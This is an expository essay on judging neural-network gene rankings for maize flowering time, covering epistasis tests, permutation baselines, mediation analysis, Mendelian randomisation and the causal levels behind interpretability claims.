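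A linear test can also detect a gene whose effect depends on another gene. Suppose gene C delays flowering by four days, but only in lines with a certain variant of gene D, and half of the lines have it. C then delays flowering by two days on average, and a TWAS with enough lines will detect that. The effect disappears from a linear test only if it averages out to about zero, and the Elastic Net screen and the clamping score would probably both miss such a gene too. The maize procedure is therefore weakest for genes with an average effect near zero, which TWAS cannot find either. It could still help with genes whose average effect is larger, but too small for the TWAS to detect, and whose interactions contribute to the predictions.

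Some of the new candidates are probably false positives, because their units carry a neighbouring gene's signal or scored highly by chance in a few networks.

A comparison with a linear model of the same genes would make the claim of epistasis more convincing. Kontolati and colleagues compared their networks with GBLUP, a linear model that uses only DNA data, and the networks predicted better in most cases. But the networks' design also drew on expression data, which may explain much of the gain, since linear models of measured expression beat GBLUP in most settings too. A fairer comparison would keep the genes, SNPs and mask, replace the S-shaped activation functions with linear ones, and retrain. If a gene ranks fifth in both versions, its rank can be explained without nonlinear effects. A drop from fifth in the original to 600th in the linear version would be much better evidence of epistasis,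 provided that replicates of the original agree with each other.

The second is an explicit test of pairs:

y = α + β_A·u_A + β_B·u_B + β_AB·u_A·u_B + ε,

with the same ancestry terms as in a GWAS. An interaction makes β_AB differ from zero. The top 100 genes form 4,950 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold would be 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. For all pairs among 1,000 genes it would be 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, which would be hard to reach with 693 lines.

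Even a significant interaction can be an artefact. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe "joint tagging", in which two measured SNPs together stand in for a third, unmeasured one. Suppose the four combinations of SNPs 1 and 2 are equally common, and a third SNP has a letter that delays flowering by four days. If that letter occurs in all the lines that have the second letter at both SNPs 1 and 2, and in no others, the average delay is four days in those lines and zero in the rest. SNPs 1 and 2 then appear to interact strongly, although they are uncorrelated and only the third SNP has any effect. Kelemen and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported many interactions affecting gene expression, which later proved to be false positives of this kind. The maize networks are quite exposed to this problem because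 they use only about 20,000 of the 15.7 million available SNPs. An analyst who finds an interaction should check whether a nearby omitted SNP explains it better.

The third is replication in new lines. The Nebraska and Michigan trials grew largely the same lines, so agreement between them shows that a result holds in a different environment, but doesn't show that it holds in different plants. If no new lines are available, an analyst could set aside 200 of the 693 lines before selecting genes and test only the most promising pairs in them. The first new lines tested should be reasonably similar to the old ones. When Kontolati and colleagues left sweet corn or tropical lines out of training, the networks adapted poorly to them, so a failure to replicate in such lines would be hard to interpret.

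### A network that comes with p-values

In *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2026) tried to give a network's ranking the error control that a GWAS has. Their network has no named units and predicts whether a person has a disease from 290,522 SNPs. They score these inputs, mostly with integrated gradients.

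They train ten networks that differ only in the random seed. A SNP's final score is its average score over the ten, multiplied by the share of networks in which its score exceeds a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 1, a SNP that averages 1.5 and exceeds the threshold in nine networks gets a final score of 1.35 and stays on the list. If it exceeds the threshold in only six, it gets 0.9 and drops out. The maize ranking has no comparable penalty for genes that score highly in only a few networks.

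They trained ten more networks on shuffled disease labels to obtain p-values. A full permutation test would have required far too many networks, so they fitted a bell-shaped curve folded at zero to the scores of all SNPs in these ten. They then drew 100 sets of artificial scores from the curve and counted how often an artificial score exceeded the real one. With 100 sets of 290,522 scores, the smallest p-value they could measure was about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

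This takes much less computing, but it gives every SNP the same null distribution, whereas in a GWAS each SNP has its own. A SNP that tends to score highly on any data, because it varies more or because of its neighbours, can therefore get a p-value that is too small. The p-values are also reliable only if the shuffled scores follow the expected curve. In a smaller test on type 1 diabetes, the scores did not follow it and the p-values were unreliable, although the networks found the region known to have the strongest association with the disease.

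Yelmen and colleagues first tested the method on diseases simulated using real DNA from Estonian volunteers, with either 100 or 1,000 causal SNPs. Half of the causal SNPs had dominant effects, which need one copy of a letter for the full effect, or recessive effects, which need two. The other half acted in pairs or groups of three. The researchers compared the network with logistic regression, the standard GWAS test for a disease, and with REGENIE, a GWAS program that also accounts for relatedness.

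The network generally had better precision, meaning a larger share of the regions it reported contained a causal SNP. But it usually found fewer causal SNPs than logistic regression, and all the methods missed most of them. Surprisingly, both the network and logistic regression mainly found interacting SNPs, with no apparent difference between them. This is probably because most of the interacting SNPs also had average effects of their own. The simulation multiplied genotypes coded as −1, 0 and 1, so a SNP's effect averages to zero only if its partner's two letters are equally common.

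They then applied the method to 1,814 people with schizophrenia and 7,325 without. The network identified one locus, on chromosome 11, with a strict threshold and seven loci, containing 14 SNPs, with a relaxed one. Logistic regression and REGENIE found nothing significant, and their strongest SNPs did not overlap with the network's.

Only the chromosome 11 locus, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ or less, passes the Bonferroni threshold of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The lead SNPs of the other six loci have p-values between 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Among 290,522 SNPs, about ten would reach 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ by chance if the p-values were accurate, so most of the relaxed list could be chance associations.

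The comparison with earlier research is more encouraging. Three of the seven loci contain a SNP that is at least modestly correlated with one previously linked to schizophrenia. Yelmen and colleagues checked 100 random SNPs, and about 5% had such a correlation. At that rate, three or more of seven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The true chance is probably higher because some loci contain several SNPs, but the comparison is still fairer than a literature search without a random baseline.

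Yelmen and colleagues suggest that nonlinear effects may explain the lack of overlap with the linear methods, but two noisy lists from a small study could also fail to overlap without such effects. Their network did not predict schizophrenia better than the linear models, and REGENIE predicted it slightly better than the network did. Much larger linear studies had already linked over a thousand regions to schizophrenia, so sample size has probably limited discovery more than linearity has. The network method is also slow, taking seven to nine hours on a data-centre graphics processor for each network, or 70 to 90 hours for ten.

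### Planted effects in height data

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, used a much larger sample of about 300,000 people from the UK Biobank, a British health study. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million SNPs. They added 400 artificial SNPs constructed to be related to height: 100 additive, 100 dominant, 100 recessive and 100 in interacting pairs. They then measured recall, the share of artificial SNPs that ranked near the top.

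| Ranking | Share of list | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAS | Top 1% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Absolute derivative | Top 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | Top 1% | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | Top 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| GWAS | Top 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Absolute derivative | Top 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
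| Integrated gradients, smoothed | Top 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The smoothed version averages the score over several noisy copies of each person's data. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.01 in the top 1% and 0.10 in the top 10%.

These results are the best evidence here that a network can find interactions that a GWAS misses. The top 1% of the network's ranking contained about a fifth of the interacting SNPs, which is about 20 times what chance would give. The network missed the other four fifths, despite having over a thousand times as many samples as each maize network.

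The GWAS failed on the interacting SNPs by design, because Reynolds and Pan kept each SNP's own correlation with height below 0.01. This restriction also explains why logistic regression did much better on interactions in Yelmen and colleagues' simulation. The GWAS also tested only for straight-line effects. A second regression per SNP with a recessive coding would probably have found nearly all the recessive SNPs, since they were about as strong as the additive SNPs, all of which the GWAS found. Testing all of the roughly 150 billion pairs formed by half a million SNPs would take a lot of computing, but with this many people even the weakest planted interactions should usually pass the Bonferroni threshold. For interactions between two SNPs, a direct search may therefore be more sensitive than a network, and it also shows which SNPs interact.

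To estimate precision, Reynolds and Pan gave another network a decoy for every real SNP, made by shuffling that SNP's values between people. If the top of the list contains 90 real SNPs and 9 decoys, about 9 of the real ones are probably there by chance too, which gives a precision of 1 − 9/90, or 0.90. For the absolute derivative, the precision in the top 1% was 0.92. This precision measures association rather than causation, because a real SNP counts as a success even if it is only correlated with a causal neighbour, and shuffling removes that correlation from its decoy. The artificial SNPs also had no correlated neighbours, which made them easier to find than real ones.

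Both this benchmark and Yelmen and colleagues' work score inputs, not hidden units, so they show what a network can learn from SNPs but do not test whether clamping a gene's unit would reveal it. Part of the benchmark is also irrelevant to the maize data, because inbred maize lines carry two identical copies of nearly every gene. Each SNP therefore has only two common genotypes, which makes dominant and recessive effects indistinguishable from additive ones. Interactions between genes are then the main kind of nonlinear genetic effect that the maize networks could find.

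### How much nonlinearity adds in human data

Kelemen and colleagues trained networks to predict 28 traits from the DNA of 125,000 people in the UK Biobank, then trained the same networks again without activation functions. A network without activation functions is a linear model, however many layers it has, because each layer only multiplies and adds. The difference in accuracy between the two versions therefore estimates how much nonlinearity helps.

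Since joint tagging can also give the nonlinear version an advantage, they tested a correction. They multiplied each SNP by its weight in an existing polygenic score, which is a weighted sum of SNPs that estimates a person's genetic tendency towards a trait. These weights already account for correlations between SNPs, so both versions start with that information. In simulations, the nonlinear version had the following advantage:

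| Source of the simulated trait | Correction | Gain from nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Additive effects, all causal SNPs measured | No | 3.7% |
| Additive effects, some causal SNPs missing | No | 1.6% |
| Additive effects, some causal SNPs missing | Yes | 0.2% |
| One third interactions, two thirds additive | Yes | 2.8% |
| Two thirds interactions, one third additive | Yes | 9.4% |
| Interactions among groups of four SNPs only | Yes | 9.5% |

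A nonlinear network's higher accuracy is not enough to infer epistasis. In the first row, the nonlinear network did better even though the trait was entirely additive and every causal SNP was available, probably because it made better use of correlated neighbouring SNPs.

In the real data, with the correction, the nonlinear networks had a median advantage of 6.9%, which fell to 3.8% when the networks also received environmental and other non-genetic variables. The results ranged from a 35% gain for blood clots in the veins to a 15% loss for fasting glucose. The nonlinear networks reached only 93% of the accuracy of the existing polygenic scores, which are linear, even though the networks received the weights from those scores as inputs.

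Kelemen and colleagues conclude that nonlinear effects contribute little to these traits. This seems right for prediction, but it is less clear that the traits involve few interactions. Linear models capture most of the average effects that interactions produce, so a small gain from a nonlinear model is compatible with either few interactions or many. In the simulations, even a trait built entirely from interactions gave a gain of less than 10%. The sample was also narrow, since 21 of the 28 traits were cancers.

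Human results may not transfer directly to maize, where researchers can grow identical plants side by side and single genes often have larger effects. Studies of model organisms have also found extensive interactions between genes (epistasis). An interaction that matters little for prediction across a population can matter a lot to a breeder who plans to edit one of the genes. These are good reasons to look beyond linear tests, but with about 111 lines per network, a small additive effect or a false positive seems more likely than epistasis to explain why a particular gene is in the maize top 100.

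### Using the methods together

GWAS and TWAS are the better starting point for finding genes in a few hundred lines. They use all the lines in each test, correct for ancestry and provide an error rate. GWAS is enough if the aim is to locate regions and only DNA data are available. TWAS is worth the extra cost if the aim is to identify single genes and the laboratory can sample a relevant tissue at the right time. Researchers who suspect that particular genes interact should test those pairs directly.

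A sensitivity ranking makes most sense when researchers have already trained a network for prediction, because clamping its units takes little extra work. The ranking is more likely to add something new if the network predicts better than its linear version. The height benchmark suggests that the case for a network is stronger with hundreds of thousands of samples.

When both kinds of result are available, the disagreements can guide the next step:

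| Result for a gene | Plausible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High in the ranking and flagged by TWAS | The gene matters, or its unit carries another gene's signal | Check where the unit's SNPs lie |
| High in the ranking and in the linear version, but not flagged by TWAS | A small additive effect | Test it in more lines |
| High in the ranking, low in the linear version | An interaction, a curved response or chance | Compare replicates, then test pairs in lines set aside earlier |
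| Flagged by TWAS, low in the ranking | Its SNPs predict its expression poorly, or a correlated unit has the credit | Measure how well the SNPs predict expression, then clamp correlated units together |
| Near a GWAS signal, but without a unit | Its expression in the sampled tissue does not vary with the trait | Add a unit fed by the SNPs in that region |

The last row would apply to mads69 if it has no unit. If the network were retrained with a unit for that region, it could assign the signal to that unit instead of to zap1, zmm15 or mads1. The same SNPs might still feed all four units, so an analyst would also have to remove them from the other three and check whether the predictions stay as accurate.

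## What the ranking says about causes

A breeder who follows up a gene from the ranking usually wants to change that gene in a real plant, but clamping changes a number inside a network that was trained on unaltered plants.

### From the network to the plant

For gene j, with ŷ for the predicted flowering time and Y for the actual one, the two effects are:

effect in the model = (average ŷ with unit j set high) − (average ŷ with unit j set low)
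effect in the world = (average Y after a breeder sets gene j high) − (average Y after a breeder sets gene j low)

Clamping directly measures a unit's effect in the model and requires no assumptions about maize. The analyst sets that unit and leaves the others alone, so any change in the prediction comes from it.

The effect in the world is not in the data, because the 693 lines differ in many genes at once and nobody set any of them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and co-workers that, for almost all causal systems, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. A larger sample of the same kind of plants would not fix this. Getting from the model to the world takes assumptions, and four of them matter most here:

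1. The unit represents the gene. If the unit carries another gene's signal, clamping it reveals nothing about editing the gene it is named after.
2. The wiring is right. If the mask sends a SNP to the wrong gene, that gene gets credit for the SNP's effect.
3. Nothing unmeasured drives both the gene and the outcome. Otherwise the two move together even if the gene does nothing.
4. The perturbed state is realistic. A clamped combination that no plant has can produce a meaningless prediction. The size of the change matters too, because disabling a gene may take its activity far below anything in the 693 lines, while clamping moves the unit by one standard deviation.

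An analyst can at least partly check the first, second and fourth assumptions by measuring expression, deliberately introducing wiring errors and measuring distances from real plants. The third is harder to check because a network that relies on a hidden common cause predicts just as well as one that relies on a real cause. No test of the network alone will distinguish the two.

### A gene that does nothing

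Suppose gene A delays flowering by one day per unit of activity and gene B has no effect. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An analyst who does not know this fits a linear model, ŷ = w_A·A + w_B·B, by ridge regression, which minimises

(mean squared error) + λ·(w_A² + w_B²).

For these two genes, the solution is

w_A = (λ + 0.19) / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81), w_B = 0.9λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81).

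With a penalty of λ = 1, the weights are 0.37 for A and 0.28 for B. Both genes have a standard deviation of 1, so these are also their clamping scores, and B ranks close behind A. The penalty spreads the weight across the two genes, as it does across two units with the same signal. The predictions are only slightly worse, since their correlation with A is still 0.98.

| Quantity | A | B | B as a share of A |
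|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the world | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Marginal association (each gene tested alone) | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Regression on both genes, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Ridge regression, penalty 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 31% |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 76% |
| Ridge regression, penalty 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 88% |
| Regression without penalty, A measured with noise | 0.48 | 0.51 | 106% |

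As the penalty grows, the ranking moves from the one unpenalised regression gives towards the one you would get by testing each gene alone. A penalised network's ranking can therefore be closer to that of an association study than you would expect from the network's more complex design.

Dropping the penalty works here only because the model includes A, measured without error. In the last row of the table, the measurement of A includes random error with a variance of 0.25. B scores higher than A there because it carries information about the true A that the noisy measurement lacks. This is a serious problem for the maize networks, whose units are rough approximations of gene activity at best. If A were missing from the model, B would score 0.9.

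Given these data, B's zero in the third row could mean either that B has no effect on flowering or that it acts only through A. If each unit of B raised A by 0.9, the correlations would be exactly the same and unpenalised regression would again give 1 and 0, but a breeder who raised B by one unit would delay flowering by 0.9 days.

Some uses of a ranking don't depend on causes. If a breeder picks lines in which B is one unit above average, those lines flower 0.9 days late on average, because they tend to have a high A as well. Editing B would not change flowering time, but B is still a useful marker for choosing among existing lines, at least until breeding separates the two genes.

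### Why genes mislead

Correlations like the one between A and B can arise in several ways in genetic data. One is linkage disequilibrium, in which particular letters at different positions in the genome tend to occur together, usually because the positions are so close that inheritance rarely separates them. Suppose A and B each depend on one SNP with two equally common letters. In inbred lines, a correlation of 0.9 between the SNPs means that 95% of lines have one of the two usual combinations. Only about 35 of the 693 maize lines, and about 6 of the 111 used for each network, would have an unusual combination that can distinguish A from B.

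Population structure can link genes that are far apart, as in the earlier example of a harmless letter that is more common in the early-flowering family. Kontolati and colleagues note that DNA markers are strongly tied to population structure and expression less so. Their units depend only on markers, so the units don't have this advantage of expression data. Correcting for ancestry reduces the problem, but it can also hide a variant that does explain why one family flowers later.

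A third source of error is pleiotropy, in which one variant affects several genes or traits. Suppose a variant changes a regulator that raises the activity of genes P and Q, and only P affects flowering. The variant may then be an input to the hidden units for both genes, and training can attribute its effect on flowering to either one. Unusual combinations of neighbouring SNPs do not help separate the two genes, because a single variant affects both. The analyst needs a variant that changes Q without changing P.

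Some differences in gene activity may also be a result of how close the plants were to flowering, rather than a cause of when they flowered. The researchers who measured expression in the maize lines sampled the whole field in about two hours, when early-flowering lines were presumably further along in their development than late ones. This could affect which genes received a unit in the network, but not the SNPs it takes as input, because flowering cannot change a plant's DNA.

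### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. In the simplest version, X is a SNP, M is the expression of a gene and Y is the flowering time:

M = a·X + noise
Y = c·X + b·M + noise
total effect of X = c + a·b

The product a·b is the indirect effect, which passes through the gene, and c is the direct effect, which covers every other route. If one letter raises expression by 0.5 and each unit of expression delays flowering by four days, the indirect effect is two days. If the total effect is three days, the direct effect is the remaining day.

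An analyst can do the same calculation inside a network. One way is to change a SNP in the input while holding one gene's unit at its original value, then compare the change in the prediction with the change when the unit is free to respond. The difference is the part of the effect that passes through the unit.

In plants, the calculation depends on more assumptions. Nothing unmeasured may affect both the SNP and the outcome, the SNP and the expression, or the expression and the outcome. The last of these is often the weakest, because soil or weather can affect a gene's activity and the flowering date together. Suppose the gene has no effect at all, and a hidden soil factor U affects both:

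M = 0.5·X + U
Y = 3·X + 2·U

Substituting U = M − 0.5·X gives Y = 2·X + 2·M, so the analysis would attribute one of the three days (2 × 0.5) to a gene that does nothing. This would happen even if the SNP had been assigned to the plants at random.

A sensitivity score holds the other units fixed, whereas a real edit lets other genes respond. This matters when one gene's effect is mediated by another. If gene A delays flowering only by activating gene C, an edit to A has an effect, but A's score could be large or zero, depending on the mask. If A's SNPs feed only A's unit, that unit has to account for the whole effect. If they also feed C's unit, C's unit may account for it instead, leaving A's score at zero. A ranking can therefore mix total effects for some genes with direct effects for others.

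### Mendelian randomisation

Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants as natural experiments. Which of a parent's two versions of a gene an offspring inherits is largely a matter of chance, so within a family the variant resembles a treatment that a researcher assigns at random. If the variant changes a gene's expression, the analyst can compare its two effects:

effect of expression on the outcome = (effect of the variant on the outcome) / (effect of the variant on expression)

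For example, if a variant raises expression by 0.5 units and delays flowering by one day, the estimated effect is a two-day delay per unit of expression. Soil and weather do not bias this estimate, because they do not influence which variant a plant inherits.

The method requires that the variant affect the gene's expression, share no common cause with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through that gene. Population structure violates the second condition, and pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium can violate the third.

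With several variants, the analyst can look for violations. Suppose SNPs 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and both affect the expression of gene G. G has no effect on flowering, but SNP 2 also changes a neighbouring gene that does:

| | Effect on G's expression | Effect on flowering | Estimate for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNP 1 | 1 | 0 days | 0 days per unit |
| SNP 2 | 0.2 | 3 days | 15 days per unit |

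The two estimates should agree if both SNPs act only through G, so their disagreement suggests that at least one SNP also affects flowering another way. A common weighted average, which gives more weight to SNPs with larger effects on expression, comes to about 0.6 days per unit. If the same two SNPs feed G's unit in a network, training adjusts the unit to predict flowering, so SNP 1 gets a weight of zero and G gets a score of three days based entirely on SNP 2.

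Mendelian randomisation weights SNPs by their effect on the gene's expression, while the maize networks weight them by how much they help predict flowering. Even with the same SNPs, nothing ties the network's result to the gene's expression, and training favours SNPs that act through some other gene. This seems a stronger reason for caution than any detail of the clamping procedure.

Mendelian randomisation also gives a standard error and a direction, both of which the sensitivity score lacks. It would still be difficult to apply to the maize data, because the lines come from different populations and many genes have only a few independent variants nearby. It also estimates the effect of modest differences among plants, which may not predict the effect of disabling a gene well.

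### A test with light

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of effect is to make the same change in a model and in the real system. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues did this for the mouse brain in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026). Optogenetics makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so researchers can silence a brain area by switching on the neurons that inhibit it. The models were recurrent networks, in which units feed back to one another over time. Each unit represented one recorded neuron.

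The researchers compared a generic network, in which any unit could excite or inhibit any other, with a constrained one. In the constrained network, each unit could only excite or only inhibit, inhibitory units could reach only their own area, connections between areas were sparse, and units sent brief pulses as real neurons do. The researchers fitted both networks to recordings made without any light and then simulated the light.

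The study began with two artificial circuits whose wiring was known, each with two areas of 250 neurons. In one circuit, signals went only from area A to area B, while the other also had connections from B to A. The recordings from the two circuits looked almost the same, so they are an example of observational data that do not determine the effects of an intervention. Silencing B changed the share of trials in which A became active by 0 percentage points in the one-way circuit and by −3 in the other. In the generic network, silencing B made A active in every trial.

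The mouse recordings came from an earlier experiment in which each animal had to remember whether something had touched its whisker and lick a spout after a sound. The networks contained 1,500 units representing neurons in six brain areas. The experimenters had silenced one area at a time in the mice, early, midway or late in the trial, and recorded how often they licked.

| | Generic network | Constrained network |
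|---|---|---|
| Artificial circuits: mismatch without light (lower is better) | 0.16–0.17 | 0.18–0.19 |
| Artificial circuits: error in the predicted effect of light | 48.5 points | 7 points |
| Mice: mismatch without light (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mice: error in the predicted effect of light | 21 points | 16 points |

In both settings, the generic network fitted the ordinary recordings better but predicted the effect of the light worse, so an analyst who chose between the networks by accuracy on held-out data would have picked the wrong one for predicting that effect.

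The improvement in mice, from an error of 21 points to 16, was modest. It was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the comparison used three to six trained networks of each type, and an error of 16 points is still large. The constrained network accurately predicted the effects of silencing three areas and underestimated the effects for the other three. The error from always predicting "no change" would be a useful baseline. When B was silenced in the artificial circuits, that prediction would have been wrong by at most 3 points.

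Sourmpis and colleagues also removed the constraints one at a time. Sparse connections gave no consistent benefit, and the rules about excitation and inhibition mattered most. They say these rules mattered because the light acts on inhibitory neurons, so a network has to represent the effects of those neurons correctly.

For maize, this suggests that a biological constraint helps most when it concerns what the experimenter will change. The maize mask limits which SNPs feed a gene's unit, but not whether the gene speeds up or delays flowering, or which other genes respond when someone edits it. So there is less reason to expect the mask to improve predictions about edits, even if it improves predictions about new lines.

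### MDM4 after P-NET

The best-known laboratory follow-up to a ranking of named units concerns MDM4, one of the genes that stood out in P-NET, the prostate cancer network. Elmarakeby and colleagues combined one further look at patient data with three kinds of experiment on prostate cells:

- In patients, extra copies of MDM4 were more common in treatment-resistant tumours than in primary ones (p < 0.00001).
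- In a screen that raised the activity of 17,255 genetic sequences in one line of prostate cancer cells, higher MDM4 activity was associated with resistance to enzalutamide, a drug that blocks androgen signalling.
- Disabling MDM4 with the gene-editing tool CRISPR significantly reduced cell growth in several prostate cancer cell lines, compared with a negative control (p < 0.0001). They used two different guide molecules to direct the edit, which makes an accidental edit elsewhere a less likely explanation.
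- A drug that inhibits MDM4 had a stronger effect on cells with a normal TP53 gene than on cells with a mutated one.

The patient data add little independent support, because P-NET learned from this kind of association. The experiments are much stronger evidence, because the researchers changed MDM4 activity themselves. They show that MDM4 affects growth and suggest that it affects drug resistance in these cells. However, P-NET predicted whether a tumour was primary or metastatic and resistant to treatment, and cells in a dish do not metastasise. The drug also inhibits the related protein MDM2, so the drug result is less specific to MDM4 than the CRISPR result.

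A single success also provides little information about the rest of the ranking. Cancer cells grow more slowly when any one of many genes is disabled, so the result needs to be compared with results for other genes. The overexpression screen covered so many genes that it could provide such a comparison for drug resistance. An analyst could count how many of P-NET's top 100 genes caused resistance, then do the same for 100 random genes and for the 100 genes that most often have extra copies in resistant tumours. If P-NET's genes did no better than the genes with extra copies, the network would have added nothing to a simple count of extra copies.

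A gene can rank low and still affect who would benefit from a treatment aimed at another gene. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that MDM4 kept a positive score after they corrected for the network's wiring, while TP53's score became negative. Yet the state of TP53 affected how well the drug against MDM4 worked.

### What an intervention on a network can establish

Researchers who study language models have had a similar debate about causal claims, although they usually want to understand the network itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of tests. The paper argues that many methods for explaining networks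 have the same weakness, since they also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

One of its experiments used a small classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, based on the values inside one layer at a time of BERT, a language model. The classifier did better than chance at every layer. But it did not do significantly better on any layer of the trained model than on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For a task about grammatical categories, it did significantly better only on the middle layers. The other layers can still contain the information needed for these tasks, because much of it is already in the words the model receives and survives even random processing.

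The paper proposes a simple test. The analyst applies the same method to B networks with random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For maize, the measure could be the number of genes in the top 100 that an association study also flagged. Untrained networks take little compute to create, so this check would be easy to add. Passing it would not show that the genes are causes, though, because a network that relies on gene B in the earlier example has learned a real pattern and would easily beat a random one.

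*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that even a correct intervention can support several explanations. The effect of changing one component is well defined, because the analyst knows the whole network. The claim that a mechanism is located there goes further, since another component might be able to do the same job. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input to two units, and its output turns on if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only one unit reproduces all of the network's normal behaviour, but setting each unit by hand shows that both matter.

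In February 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, proposed that researchers match each claim to a level of the causal hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Level | Question | Example for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B vary together? | Does a unit's value go along with late predictions? |
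| Intervention | Does changing A change B on average? | Does clamping the unit move the average prediction? |
| Counterfactual | Would B have been different in this particular case? | Would this plant's prediction have been earlier with a lower value? |

Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims, taken from 50 papers on the internals of neural networks, with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could imply a higher level than the method supports.

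That figure is quite uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main classification under human supervision, and when seven models repeated it, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. The result depends heavily on how one interprets a few common verbs. The study counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Since the paper itself classifies the word in two ways, many of the apparent overstatements may be ordinary shorthand.

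The levels are still useful for the maize ranking if the analyst says which system they apply to. Clamping a unit intervenes only on the network, even if the unit is named after a gene. The evidence about the plants remains associational because the network learned only from unaltered plants.

Joshi and colleagues also seem too strict about counterfactuals inside a network. They argue that replacing an internal value falls short of the third level, because a counterfactual requires a model of everything the researcher holds fixed. A network that always gives the same output for the same input is itself that model, so clamping a unit for one plant shows exactly what the network would have predicted for that plant. Counterfactual questions about the plant itself are much harder to answer. Inbred lines help, because a breeder can grow edited and unedited copies of one line side by side.

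Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A high clamping score shows relevance, meaning that the prediction depends on the unit, but it does not show what the unit does. To establish a role, researchers should state what the component is supposed to do and predict both what should change after an intervention and what should not. For example, they might hypothesize that a maize gene delays flowering by reducing the activity of a second gene. Disabling the first gene should then raise the second gene's activity and bring flowering forward, but it should have little effect if the second gene is already disabled.

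They also argue that a network may rely on patterns that differ from the processes that produced its training data, so a mechanism in the network is a hypothesis about the world that needs independent evidence. This argument is the most relevant of the three to the maize ranking. Random networks and careful wording can prevent false claims about the network, but only new data or experiments can show whether the plants work the same way.

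### The ranking as a guide to experiments

Supporters of these rankings reasonably reply that a ranking need not prove anything about causes if it helps a laboratory choose what to test. Kontolati and colleagues present their method as a complementary tool for prioritising candidate genes, including genes to edit. *The Dead Salmons* likewise exempts exploratory, hypothesis-generating work from its demands.

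The benefit could be large even if most of the top-ranked genes don't affect the trait. Suppose 40 of 1,000 candidate genes affect flowering and a laboratory can edit only 20. If it picks them at random, it will find 0.8 causes on average and has a 56% chance of finding at least one. If it picks from the top-ranked genes instead, and 15% of those are causes, it will find three on average and has a 96% chance of finding at least one. B's high rank in the earlier example would waste only one edit, as long as the laboratory also tested A.

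Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because a laboratory with the maize data could also use the association study, whose list is shorter and includes several genes that earlier experiments had confirmed. The ranking has to find causes missing from that list, at a higher rate than the study's next-ranked genes would.

A laboratory would need to edit about 110 genes from each list to distinguish a success rate of 15% from one of 4% with reasonable confidence. Editing that many is unrealistic in maize plants but feasible in cells, where one screen can cover thousands of genes. Reports of single successes cannot replace this test, because laboratories are more likely to publish successes than failures.

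Joshi and colleagues respond to the related defence that an explanation of a network is good if it helps with a practical task. They accept that such success is valuable but argue that it supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the task and fail elsewhere. This limit is fair, because a ranking that finds good candidates in one set of lines may rely on family differences that do not exist in another.

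The defence also fails when the ranking is the last step before a decision. A list of genes for a preliminary experiment can be useful even if it contains many errors. But a breeding programme needs experimental evidence about the top gene before editing it in all its lines, and a company needs the same for a top-ranked protein before designing a drug around it.

### Wording for each level of evidence

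Verbs such as "drives", "controls" and "regulates" usually imply an effect in the world, and "important" leaves open whether a gene matters to the network or to the plant. It is safer to name the thing that someone changed and the thing that moved. For a gene G, the evidence could support the following statements:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Clamping in one network | "Setting G's unit high or low moves this network's average prediction by two days." |
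| Similar scores in replicate networks and with several replacement values | "Networks with this design and these data consistently rely on G's unit." |
| The unit also matches G's measured expression in new lines, better than in untrained networks | "The networks rely on a unit that tracks G's expression." |
| An association study with correction for ancestry | "G's expression is associated with flowering time in these lines." |
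| Mendelian randomisation with several independent variants that agree | "G's expression probably affects flowering time, if these variants act only through G." |
| Edited and unedited copies of the same line, grown together | "Disabling G delays flowering by two days in this line and field." |
| The same edit in several lines and environments | "Disabling G generally delays flowering in maize of this kind." |
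| Edits to G and H, alone and together, with measurements of H's activity | "G affects flowering at least partly through H." |
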